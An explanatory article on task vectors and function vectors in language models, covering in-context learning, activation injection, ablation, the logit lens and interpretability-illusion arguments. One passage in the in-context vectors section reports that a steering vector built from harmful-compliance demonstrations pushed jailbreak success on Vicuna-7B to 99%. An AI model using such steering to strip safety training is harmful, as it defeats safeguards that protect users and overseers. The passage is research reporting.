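# Task vectors in language models and the idea that answers are looked up by direction

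## How a language model processes a prompt with examples

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a capable model continues with "Yellow". The prompt doesn't state the rule, which is to name the usual colour of the thing on the left. The model infers the task from the examples in the prompt, and its learned parameters, called weights, don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. Each worked pair ("Apple → Red") is a demonstration, and the new input ("Corn") is the query. A model that receives the query with no demonstrations works zero-shot, and nothing in "Corn →" alone indicates that the answer should be a colour.

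The example comes from *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023), which asks how the model gets from the demonstrations to the answer. To produce "Yellow", the model must in effect follow the instruction "give the colour". It might form a compact summary of the demonstrations and then apply it to "Corn". Or it might form no separate summary and instead compare "Corn" with "Apple" and "Lime" directly, building the answer from the resemblance, much as nearest-neighbour methods in statistics predict a new case from the most similar old ones. The architecture permits both, because the demonstrations remain accessible at every stage of processing, so the question has to be settled by experiment. In 2023, two groups found that a single vector (a list of numbers) taken from inside the model could often replace the demonstrations.

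### The running sum at one position

The models discussed here are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector, called the embedding, in a table of learned numbers. In the largest GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, GPT-J (an open model with six billion parameters) has 28, and the largest Llama 2 has 80. After each layer, the model has an updated vector, called the hidden state, for every token position.

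A layer contains two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions. For the position it is updating, it computes how much to draw on that position and on each earlier one, mixes information from their hidden states in those proportions, and adds the result to the current position. A layer has many heads, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that one can treat them as working independently, with outputs that simply add up. The other component, the feed-forward block (also called a multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time and applies a nonlinear function to the vector there. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the whole step for a single position as

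h_l = h_(l−1) + m_l + Σ_j a_lj

where h_l is the hidden state after layer l, m_l is the output of that layer's feed-forward block, and a_lj is the output of its attention head number j. The sum runs over all the heads in the layer, 16 of them in GPT-J. Every term is a vector of the same length. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling that the model applies to what each component takes in.

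Each layer adds to the hidden state, so whatever one component contributes stays available to later layers unless another component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Feed-forward blocks have no access to other positions, so anything the hidden state at the last arrow contains about "Apple → Red" must have arrived through attention heads. For this reason, Todd and colleagues searched for the task only in the heads.

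After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

### Activations, weights and the two meanings of "task vector"

Hidden states and the outputs of heads and blocks are activations, which the model computes afresh for each prompt. The weights are the fixed numbers in the embedding table, the heads, the blocks and the output matrix, and they determine how the model computes each activation from the one before. Both activations and weights form vectors, but in different spaces. In the largest GPT-2, a vector in activation space has 1,600 coordinates, while one in weight space has about 1.56 billion.

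Unfortunately the literature uses the name "task vector" in both spaces. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, coined it for weights. They took a pretrained model, fine-tuned it (trained it further) on one task, and subtracted the old weights from the new:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained

Adding τ to the pretrained weights gives back the fine-tuned model, while subtracting a multiple of τ moves the weights in the opposite direction. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted a multiple of the resulting τ from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss in general text prediction. Using a random vector of the same magnitude left the share at 4.8%, so the direction of the change mattered, not only its size.

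Hendel and colleagues then used the same name for hidden states, acknowledging in a footnote that they were overloading it. The older sense is still in use, for example in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), which defines a task vector as a difference of weights. Adding a vector to the weights changes the model itself and so affects every prompt, while a vector placed among the activations alters only one run, at chosen positions.

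Here, "task vector" means only a hidden state that comes from a prompt with demonstrations and makes the model do the task when put into another prompt. A "function vector" is the variant that Todd and colleagues build by summing the average outputs of selected attention heads. "Weight-difference vector" refers to what Ilharco and colleagues introduced, and includes the time vectors that come from fine-tuning on text from a single year or month.

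### Directions

A direction is what remains of a vector when one ignores its length. The usual measure of how far two vectors agree in direction is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) and |u| is the length of u. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

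Suppose a toy model has hidden states with only two entries. The component of a state along the direction d = (0.8, 0.6) represents the strength of the request for a colour. The component along the perpendicular direction e = (−0.6, 0.8) represents the object in the query, with a value of 5 for corn. If the hidden state at the arrow in the bare query "Corn →" is (−3, 4), its dot product with d is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0 and its dot product with e is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so it encodes corn and no request for a colour. Adding the vector (4, 3), which is five times d, changes the state to (1, 7). Its dot product with d is now 5 and its dot product with e is still 5, so the state encodes both corn and a request for a colour.

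Both entries of the state changed in this example, but only one of the two meaningful quantities did. In a real transformer, too, a single entry doesn't necessarily mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space of hidden states, together with the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore often look for meaningful directions in this space instead of interpreting single entries.

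A common way to find such a direction is to train a linear probe. The researcher collects hidden states from many prompts, labels each one by whether its prompt asks for a colour, and fits a direction w and a threshold b so that w · h is above b for one label and below it for the other. In the toy model, w = d and b = 2.5 would work. For a quantity such as a year, the probe predicts the number as w · h plus a constant. If the probe succeeds on prompts not used to fit it, the hidden states contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A probe cannot show whether any later layer uses that information.

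Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity much closer to zero in high dimensions than the two-dimensional picture suggests. In 1,600 dimensions, the typical value is about 0.025 above or below zero, so a similarity of 0.2 is far larger than expected by chance. But if all hidden states share a large common component, their similarities will be high whatever the tasks, so a high similarity means little until it is compared with the similarity for unrelated tasks.

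### The older case of word vectors

The idea that directions in a language model carry meaning is older than the transformer. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took the word vectors from a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model, and found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector very close to "queen". Their method assumes that every pair of words in the same relation differs by the same offset. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", it computes

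y = x_b − x_a + x_c

from the three word vectors and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to y. On 8,000 grammatical questions of the type "see is to saw as return is to what?", the best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, where guessing would succeed in a small fraction of one percent. In the same year Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, also used the example in the paper that introduced word2vec, a much cheaper way of learning such vectors.

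The arithmetic is less exact than its reputation suggests. The word2vec paper excludes the words in the question from the search for the answer. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, included them and found that the nearest word was then the starting word (the counterpart of "king") in 93% of cases. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that including them lowered accuracy on a standard test set from 0.74 to 0.21. The offset still contributes something. In one of the sets of word vectors that Linzen examined, the usual method scored 0.60 on average, against 0.24 for a method that ignores the offset and returns the nearest neighbour of the starting word.

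There is also a theoretical reason to expect some structure of this kind. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives it in a mathematical model of how often words occur together. The model also explains an earlier observation that the analogies persist even after all the word pairs that exemplify the relation are removed from the training text.

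Some tasks, such as producing antonyms, cannot be done by adding a fixed vector to a word's vector. If adding v turned "big" into "small" and adding it again turned "small" back into "big", then 2v = 0, so v would be zero and the two words would have the same vector. Todd and colleagues use this argument to distinguish their function vectors from word-vector arithmetic. A constant vector that makes a model produce antonyms in both directions must change what the later layers compute, rather than shift one word's vector onto another's.

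### Three operations on a running model

Injection puts a chosen vector into the model during a run. The experimenter either replaces a hidden state with the vector, as Hendel and colleagues did, or adds the vector to the state, as Todd and colleagues did, and then lets the remaining layers run as usual. In the toy model, adding (4, 3) preserved the information about corn, but replacing the state (−3, 4) with (4, 3) would erase that information at the arrow. The model could then answer "Yellow" only if later attention heads copied it again from the position of the word "Corn".

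If injecting a vector makes the model answer a bare "Corn →" with "Yellow", and injecting a random vector of the same length does not, then the first vector is sufficient, given the rest of the network, to make the model perform the task. But the model may not rely on such a vector when it processes real demonstrations, because the injection may work through a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary prompts.

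Ablation tests whether the model needs a component for a task. The experimenter disables the component, for instance by fixing the output of one attention head at zero or at its average over many prompts, and measures what the model can no longer do. If the model fails at colour answers but keeps its other abilities, it normally relies on that component for the colour task. If many abilities fail, the ablation may have damaged the model generally, and comparing the result with the ablation of randomly chosen heads helps to distinguish the two cases. If performance holds up, the disabled head may still have been contributing, because other heads may do the same job.

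The third operation reads the run without changing it. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) proposed taking a hidden state from the middle of the network and multiplying it directly by the output matrix, skipping the remaining layers. This method, called the logit lens, produces a ranking of vocabulary tokens. In GPT-2, the earliest layers often gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of the right general type, and later ones gradually approached the final prediction. A plausible explanation is that each layer adds to the running sum, so intermediate states stay in roughly the same coordinates as the last one.

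The logit lens shows which output words a hidden state would favour if the model stopped there. Sensible words are a useful clue to what the state encodes, but this evidence is correlational and does not show that the words play any part in the computation. The absence of sensible words proves even less, because the lens can miss information that the state contains. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On one text, it produced nothing interpretable from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo before layer 21. Their method, the tuned lens, trains a separate translation from each layer into the final layer's coordinates. It recovered sensible predictions from the same hidden states.

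## The idea that a prompt looks up a stored procedure

In word-vector arithmetic, one direction does one simple job, such as moving "king" towards "queen". François Chollet's essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (October 2023) extends this picture to whole procedures. It describes a language model as a database of millions of "vector programs", which the model acquired as a by-product of learning to predict text. Each program is a highly nonlinear function from the model's vector space to itself. A prompt is a query to this database. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" are the key, which points to a location in program space, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are the program's inputs.

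This database is continuous, unlike an ordinary one. "Lyrically rephrase this text in the style of" points to a neighbouring location and retrieves a program that behaves almost the same. A prompt can also retrieve a program that lies between those the model learned, so users can retrieve more than training stored, though some of it will be wrong.

Chollet infers that the model fetches a program and does not understand the request. "Rewrite" and "rephrase" convey the same information about the task, so a system that understood the user would do equally well with either, but in practice people need to try different wordings. This argument is weaker than it looks, because wording is also evidence about what kind of text should follow, and any system that infers the task from evidence will respond to it, whatever its mechanism. Chollet also mentions the phrase "think step by step", but this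 may help for a different reason, since it leads the model to write out intermediate steps that it can then use. The essay reports no experiments and calls the database "only a mental model", so testing the idea requires a more exact version.

### A formula and a comparison with programming

Hendel and colleagues supply the formula. Let T be the transformer, S the demonstrations and x the query. In general the output T([S, x]) could depend on S and x in any way at all. They propose that in-context learning has a simpler structure:

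T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

Here A turns the demonstrations into a vector θ without using the query, and f applies the rule that θ specifies to the query without using the demonstrations. The idea comes from statistical learning theory, where a learner chooses one function from a fixed family, called a hypothesis class, by setting its parameters. In the family of linear classifiers, for example, each θ gives the function θ · x. In a language model, the family would consist of everything the network can do with a query when influenced by one vector. Hendel and colleagues place the boundary between A and f at some layer L. The layers up to L compute θ at the final arrow and the remaining layers apply it, though the architecture does not enforce this separation.

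The formula doesn't imply that the model looks up a stored procedure. Suppose the demonstrations are 1 → 3 and 2 → 6. A model could fit a line through the origin, obtain θ = 3, and answer the query 5 with 15. This would satisfy the formula exactly, even if the model had not stored "multiply by 3" beforehand. Hendel and colleagues call A a "learning algorithm".

Todd and colleagues come closer to Chollet. They compare their function vectors to function references in programming. A program can hold a reference to a sorting routine, pass it around and run the routine later, although the reference itself cannot sort anything. Similarly, they argue, a function vector triggers a procedure that the rest of the network carries out. They also contrast their work with earlier methods that added task representations to a model, since function vectors "already exist" inside it. But a function vector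 consists of activations, and only the weights persist between prompts. A model can instead store the ability to produce the vector from demonstrations, and the way its later layers respond to it.

### Feed-forward blocks as memories

An older proposal gives "look-up" a mechanical sense. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, point out that one can write a feed-forward block, leaving out constant terms, as

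FF(h) = Σ_i ReLU(h · k_i) v_i

where h is the vector that enters the block and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each key k_i is a direction, and if its dot product with h is positive, the block adds the matching value v_i in proportion. Both keys and values are weights. Key-value memory networks, a design from 2015, use almost the same formula, except that they normalise the coefficients so that they add up to one.

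Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, a key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. Each key is paired with a value, which the logit lens converts into a ranking of next words. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the word that actually followed the key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower ten layers, the rate was close to zero.

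The model also combined many memories at once. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single memory. Blending hundreds of weak predictions in this way fits Chollet's continuous database better than a store of separate records.

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) revisited the proposal with newer models. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that break activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. In one test, classifiers used such features to recognise properties of unseen text. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the feed-forward memories scored 0.827 and the autoencoder 0.846. But a transformer with random weights scored 0.798, so this test provides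 little evidence about what training stored in the memories.

Key-value memories suggest how a constant vector could select a procedure. Suppose a key whose value favours "Yellow" has a dot product of −2 with the hidden state for corn and −5 with the one for lime, so neither state activates the memory. Adding a task vector for "name the colour", whose dot product with the key is 3, raises the total for corn to 1, which activates the memory, and the total for lime to −2, which does not. The same vector would activate other memories for lime. This toy calculation ignores layer normalisation, and the evidence from Geva and colleagues concerns patterns in text, not tasks. Hendel and colleagues leave open how the later layers use θ.

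### Rival accounts and their overlap with look-up

Alternatively, the model might learn the task on the spot. While processing the prompt, it might apply to the demonstrations something like gradient descent, which trains models by adjusting their parameters step by step to reduce error. Hendel and colleagues cite studies in which transformers trained from scratch on linear regression behaved much like this. Such a process could still end in a single θ, as in the example of multiplying by 3. It conflicts with look-up only because look-up requires the procedure to exist before the prompt.

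Even learning and look-up can share the same arithmetic. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) connects linear layers trained by gradient descent to key-value systems. Each training step adds to the weight matrix W the product of an error vector e_t and an input x_t, so the trained layer responds to a new input x with

W x = W_0 x + Σ_t e_t (x_t · x)

where W_0 is the matrix before training. The old inputs act as keys and the error vectors as values. If a model did gradient descent on its demonstrations in this way, it would in effect be looking things up among them. What separates the two accounts is the origin of the entries, which come from the pretraining text in one case and from the prompt in the other.

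A second family of explanations treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. The model considers the tasks it knows, updates their probabilities as it reads the demonstrations, and averages the answers:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_k P(answer | task k, query) · P(task k | demonstrations)

Suppose "name the colour" and "copy the word" are equally likely at first. The demonstration "Orange → Orange" fits both, so for "Corn →" the model should divide its probability between "Yellow" and "Corn". Adding "Lime → Green" makes copying very unlikely and moves nearly all the probability to "Yellow". *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) calls this view the theoretical foundation for task vectors.

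Bayesian retrieval is also the rival explanation that fits best with look-up. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, describe it as "lookup-and-mix". They trained small transformers on sequences from a few hidden sources, such as loaded dice. In the middle layers, the hidden state was roughly a weighted average of one task vector per source, plus terms for the position and the current token, and the weights followed the Bayesian probabilities. Models trained on many different sources could also learn new ones, but this ability depended on other directions, nearly at right angles to the task vectors.

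The model might instead copy from similar demonstrations. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what followed it. Hendel and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies such heads as a likely main mechanism of in-context learning. Strict copying cannot explain the answer "Yellow" to "Corn →", because neither word appears earlier in the prompt. A looser version would have to match corn to similar items and then produce a word that no demonstration contains. Copying is also a look-up, but in the prompt instead of the weights. It does not fit the formula, because the model has to use the demonstrations again after reading the query.

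The same architecture can support either mechanism. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With few chains, the network condensed each sequence into a vector that identified its chain. Transplanting that vector into another sequence made the network predict by the rules of the chain the vector came from. With more than about 94 chains, the network first developed an induction head, which estimated the next state from the states that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence.

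### Five claims that can fail separately

The simplest claim in the look-up idea is that one vector is enough to convey the task. This claim would be doubtful if injecting the vector recovered only a small part of the accuracy that demonstrations give, or if experimenters needed many vectors at different positions. Some tasks may have no short summary. Yan and colleagues hid a balanced string of brackets among random tokens, so that the model had to keep track of exactly which brackets had come before. The number of unclosed brackets left 58–84% of the variation in the hidden states unexplained, while the full sequence of brackets left about 3%.

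The formula also requires that the vector not depend on the query. This claim would be wrong if a vector computed with "Plum" as the query failed for "Corn", or if vectors tailored to each query worked much better. There is some reason to expect a dependence, because each attention head has a fixed total of attention. More attention to the demonstrations means less to the rest of the prompt, and the split varies with the query. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) describes the effect of demonstrations on each head as a scaling plus an addition, and a single added vector leaves out the scaling.

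A third claim is that the weights contained the procedure before the model received the prompt. If a model succeeded at a task with no counterpart in its training data, that would be evidence against the claim, so researchers test models on demonstrations with altered labels. The claim can also be partly true. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), the model learned the facts in pretraining, but the task vectors that let it recall the right kind of fact from demonstrations emerged through fine-tuning.

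In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet argued that, as this claim implies, a model that can only "memorize, fetch, apply" cannot adapt to novelty. He pointed to GPT-4o's score of 5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. OpenAI's o3 had just reached 87.5% with a large amount of computation, and Chollet speculated that it searches through written chains of reasoning and so recombines stored programs into new ones. Models have since become much better at adapting. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% on unfamiliar games without instructions when the set-up preserved the model's reasoning between requests, and 62.7% when the model could carry forward only its own notes. Fetching alone cannot explain what such a system does over a long run. Each step might still be retrieval, though, and the task-vector experiments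 examine something closer to a single step.

Chollet's continuous database adds the claim that nearby directions represent similar concepts. Paraphrases of one request should then give similar vectors, and unrelated tasks should give clearly less similar ones. If unrelated tasks were just as close, the distance between vectors would reveal little about how the tasks are related. A harder test is to use a vector halfway between those for "translate into French" and "translate into Spanish". The Bayesian account predicts that the model will split its probability between a French word and a Spanish one, whereas Chollet's account suggests an intermediate procedure, perhaps one that produces something like Catalan.

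Finally, the pattern should hold across tasks and models. Hendel and colleagues used 18 tasks with one-token answers, and Todd and colleagues describe their 40 or so tasks as relatively simple. A single failure would prove little, but failure throughout a family of models, or on every task that takes several steps, would matter. Yan and colleagues note that researchers define task vectors in different ways, sometimes with contradictory results, so a failure counts for more if it persists with another extraction method.

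## Replacing the examples with a single vector

The look-up idea requires a vector that can replace the demonstrations and does not depend on the query. In 2023, two groups independently found vectors that come close to this. They tested simple tasks, such as naming a capital city or forming a plural, on open models released between 2021 and 2023, which are far weaker than current ones.

### Moving a hidden state between prompts

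In an ordinary run on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the two stages of the formula f(x; A(S)) can mix. The early layers can attend to "Corn" while they build the hidden state at the last arrow, so that state may depend on the query. The later layers can attend to "Apple → Red" again, so they may not need a summary of the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues designed a procedure that prevents both problems.

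Researchers first run the model on the demonstrations with a dummy query, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", and save the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L as the task vector θ. This vector may contain something about plums, but nothing about corn. They then run the model on "Corn →" alone, replace the hidden state at the arrow after layer L with θ, and let the remaining layers finish. If the model answers "Yellow", the information that the task is to name a colour must have come from θ, since the second prompt has no demonstrations. The later layers must have fetched the information about corn again from the position of that word.

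Blocking the model's attention to the query would be a simpler way to make θ independent of it, but Hendel and colleagues tried this and got poor results.

The formula does not specify the layer L where the first stage ends, so the researchers tested different values of L on a separate development set and kept the best one. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer, as one would expect. If L is too small, the vector does not yet encode the task from the demonstrations, and if L is too large, too few layers remain to process the query and apply the task to it. The peak was in a similar place for all three LLaMA models (open models that Meta released in 2023), although they have 32, 40 and 60 layers.

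The 18 tasks covered letters and lists, translation, grammar and factual knowledge. Besides LLaMA, the researchers used GPT-J and three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. With the vector, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. With neither, they were right only 10–20% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 87% accuracy across the tasks with demonstrations, 79% with the vector and 15% with neither.

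These averages hide large differences between tasks. In the same LLaMA model, the vector for the past tense raised accuracy from 1% to 100%, slightly above the 98% reached with demonstrations. In the Pythia models, the vector kept only 34–66% of normal accuracy for translation from English into Spanish, but 85–93% from Spanish into English. One task, giving the first letter in a list, hardly tests the vector, because the largest LLaMA model already gave that letter 96% of the time when asked to continue the list without demonstrations.

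Hendel and colleagues also checked whether θ depends on the particular demonstrations and dummy query. They made 50 vectors for each task in the smallest LLaMA model, varying both. Vectors for the same task were closer to one another than to vectors for other tasks, so the task influences θ more than the choice of examples does. θ could still depend on the query to a lesser degree.

### Averaging the outputs of a few attention heads

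Todd and colleagues began with a similar experiment. They averaged GPT-J's hidden state at the last token over many prompts that demonstrated antonyms, then added the average to the hidden state at layer 12 while the model processed a single new word. The model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. This suggested that the hidden state contained information about the task, and they looked for a vector with a stronger effect by identifying the attention heads that carry this information.

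For each head j in layer l, they computed the average output over 100 prompts p_i, each with ten correct demonstrations of the task t:

ā_lj(t) = (1/100) Σ_i a_lj(p_i)

They then needed prompts in which the task was missing but everything else looked the same. To get them, they shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that "big" might come with "early" and "late" with "small". On such a prompt, which they write as p̃, the model usually gives the correct answer y a lower probability. The experimenters run the model on p̃ again, but this time fix the output of one head at its average from the correct prompts. The gain in probability is the head's causal indirect effect:

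CIE(a_lj) = f(p̃ | a_lj := ā_lj(t))[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here f(p̃)[y] is the probability the model gives to y, and := marks the replacement. If replacing the head's output raises the probability of "small" after the shuffled antonyms from 0.10 to 0.25, the head's effect is 0.15. A head that only conveys the format of the prompt should score close to zero, because its output is much the same whether or not the answers are shuffled.

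In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues averaged this score over 18 tasks, with 25 shuffled prompts for each, and selected the ten highest-scoring of the model's 448 heads. For most tasks, adding more heads brought little further improvement. In larger models they used more, up to 100 of the 5,120 heads in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The function vector for a task is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs:

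v_t = Σ_(selected heads) ā_lj(t)

The selected heads are the same for every task. The vectors for antonyms and for capital cities differ only because these heads produce different average outputs on the two kinds of prompt.

To test a function vector, the experimenters add it to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, translation into French, past tenses and plurals. GPT-NeoX is an open model from 2022 with 20 billion parameters.

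| Model | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, with vector | Shuffled demonstrations | Shuffled demonstrations, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Shuffled demonstrations are an easier test than zero-shot prompts, because a jumbled list of countries and capitals still shows that the answer should be a capital, which leaves less for the vector to supply. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vector barely helped on a few tasks, including finding synonyms, classifying the sentiment of film reviews and naming an athlete's sport.

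All these percentages count only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten demonstrations, so a model that knew only half the world's capitals could still score 100%. The 57.5% for GPT-J is a share of what the model can do with demonstrations, and it should be compared with the 80–90% in Hendel and colleagues' experiments, not with their raw accuracies. However, when Todd and colleagues included the other queries for GPT-J, accuracy fell only slightly on a few tasks.

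### Ordinary sentences and late layers

A vector that worked only after an arrow or in a question-and-answer format might encode the prompt's format more than the task. Todd and colleagues therefore took vectors from one format and tested them in 20 others. The vectors raised GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, though results varied widely between formats.

The experimenters also tried ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x within five tokens in 0.3% of cases without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. Even when the prompt said that the word x "can be understood as a synonym for", the vector raised the rate of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%. In these tests, the experimenters added the vector again for every new token, so it kept affecting the output as the model wrote.

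Some outputs suggest that the vector contains more than the demonstrations showed. The French vector came from a list of single words, but when GPT-J used it to complete "The word 'daily' means", it wrote "tous les jours". In another example, it translated the word and then continued in French. A vector for "translate this word" and a vector for "write in French" would both pass the single-word test, and the longer outputs fit the second description at least as well.

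On many tasks, the vectors lose nearly all their effect when added in late layers. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy falls sharply if the vector is added after layer 48 of 80. Todd and colleagues take this as evidence that the vector triggers a computation in the middle layers. If it directly raised the scores of certain output words, it should work just as well near the end, because the running sum would carry it to the output. The drop was steepest in the largest models. Hidden states usually grow longer from layer to layer, which would reduce the influence of a fixed-length vector added late, but this would suggest a gradual decline. The pattern was weaker for tasks in which the model picks an item from the prompt, such as the only fruit in a list of animals. In GPT-J, accuracy on these tasks changed much less from layer to layer.

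### Why replacing and adding give different results

Both groups injected vectors at the last token, but Hendel and colleagues replaced the hidden state there, while Todd and colleagues added to it. Replacement is the stricter test of the formula because the later layers have only θ at that position and whatever they can read at other positions. Addition keeps what the model has already computed about the query and the sentence. It is the natural choice for ordinary text, where replacing the state at the last word would also erase much of the context.

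Adding a vector works poorly when the vector is a complete hidden state. Todd and colleagues found that adding the average state for a task raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy on the six tasks from 5.5% to only 9.5%. Layer normalisation probably explains part of this, because it rescales the sum of two states of similar length so that it has roughly the same effect as their average. The request for a colour then has about as much influence as whatever the model was going to do after a bare "Corn →". Replacing the state removes that second influence. A function vector reduces the problem in another way, since it contains only the output of a few heads and leaves out most of what is in a complete state.

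The results for single tasks also differ. In one of Todd and colleagues' comparisons, the function vector for the past tense reached 19.7% accuracy in GPT-J, whereas Hendel and colleagues got at least 74% with the corresponding task vector in every model they tested. We cannot use this gap to measure the effect of replacing alone, because the word lists and prompt formats also differed, and only Hendel's group tuned the layer to maximise accuracy.

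### In-context vectors

In the same period, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) introduced a third method in *In-context Vectors*, with the more practical aim of controlling the style and content of longer texts. Their demonstrations are pairs such as an offensive sentence x and a polite version y. They run the model on x and y separately and record the hidden state at the last token of each, in all layers. For each pair, they subtract the state for x from the state for y. They then use principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences are most spread out, and this direction is the in-context vector v.

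When the model processes a new text, they add v to the hidden state at every token and in every layer,

h_new = h + λ v

and then rescale the result to the length of the original h. Each layer has its own segment of v, and the number λ sets the strength.

Without demonstrations, 79.8% of outputs from Falcon-7B, an open model from 2023, were toxic. Putting five demonstrations in the prompt reduced this to 73.1%, while using the same demonstrations to make a vector reduced it to 34.8%. However, with the vector, the rewritten sentences shared fewer words with the reference versions. The same technique can also undo safety training. When the prompt for the chat model Vicuna-7B included five demonstrations of compliance with harmful requests, 44% of attacks succeeded. With a vector made from those demonstrations and λ = 0.2, 99% succeeded.

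We can learn little from these results about how a model normally uses demonstrations. The model never receives x and y together, so it cannot infer the task from a prompt, and the vector works far better than the demonstrations it comes from. The vector also seems to act differently from a function vector. When Liu and colleagues added it only in Falcon's last layer, toxicity still fell to 38.4%, whereas adding it only in the first or the middle layer had almost no effect. Function vectors show nearly the opposite pattern. Much of the effect here may come from making polite words more likely at the output, without triggering a procedure in the intermediate layers.

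### Whether the model relies on such a vector

These injections show that a vector is sufficient for a task, but they might work through a route that ordinary prompts leave idle. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a tiny network in which exactly this happens. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x again:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h_2 + h_3

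The first hidden value has no influence on the output. The second could influence it but is zero for every input, so the third determines the output. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1), and wants it to behave as if the input were 5. The experimenter copies over only one component of the state from a run on 5, the one along the direction (1, 1, 0). This changes the state to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, as intended. The effect comes entirely from the second value, which no real input changes, even though the result makes the direction appear to carry the input.

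Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences about two people, such as one where Mary and John go to a shop and John hands some milk to somebody, so the right answer is "Mary". They used training to find a direction inside one feed-forward block that transferred information about the order of the names from one sentence to another. Copying the component along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but copying all the block's activations strengthened that preference by 8%. The block as a whole evidently didn't carry this information to the output, although one direction within it could be made to do so.

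Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such cases illusions because they see them as ordinary facts about how networks distribute information. They point out that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the third hidden value actually produces the output, yet it loses 80% of its effect under the test and so counts as illusory. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point and argued that a partial shift matters, since several components usually contribute to one answer. The reply weakens the test more than the underlying warning, because even Wu and colleagues accept that an intervention can have an effect through values that were inactive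 before.

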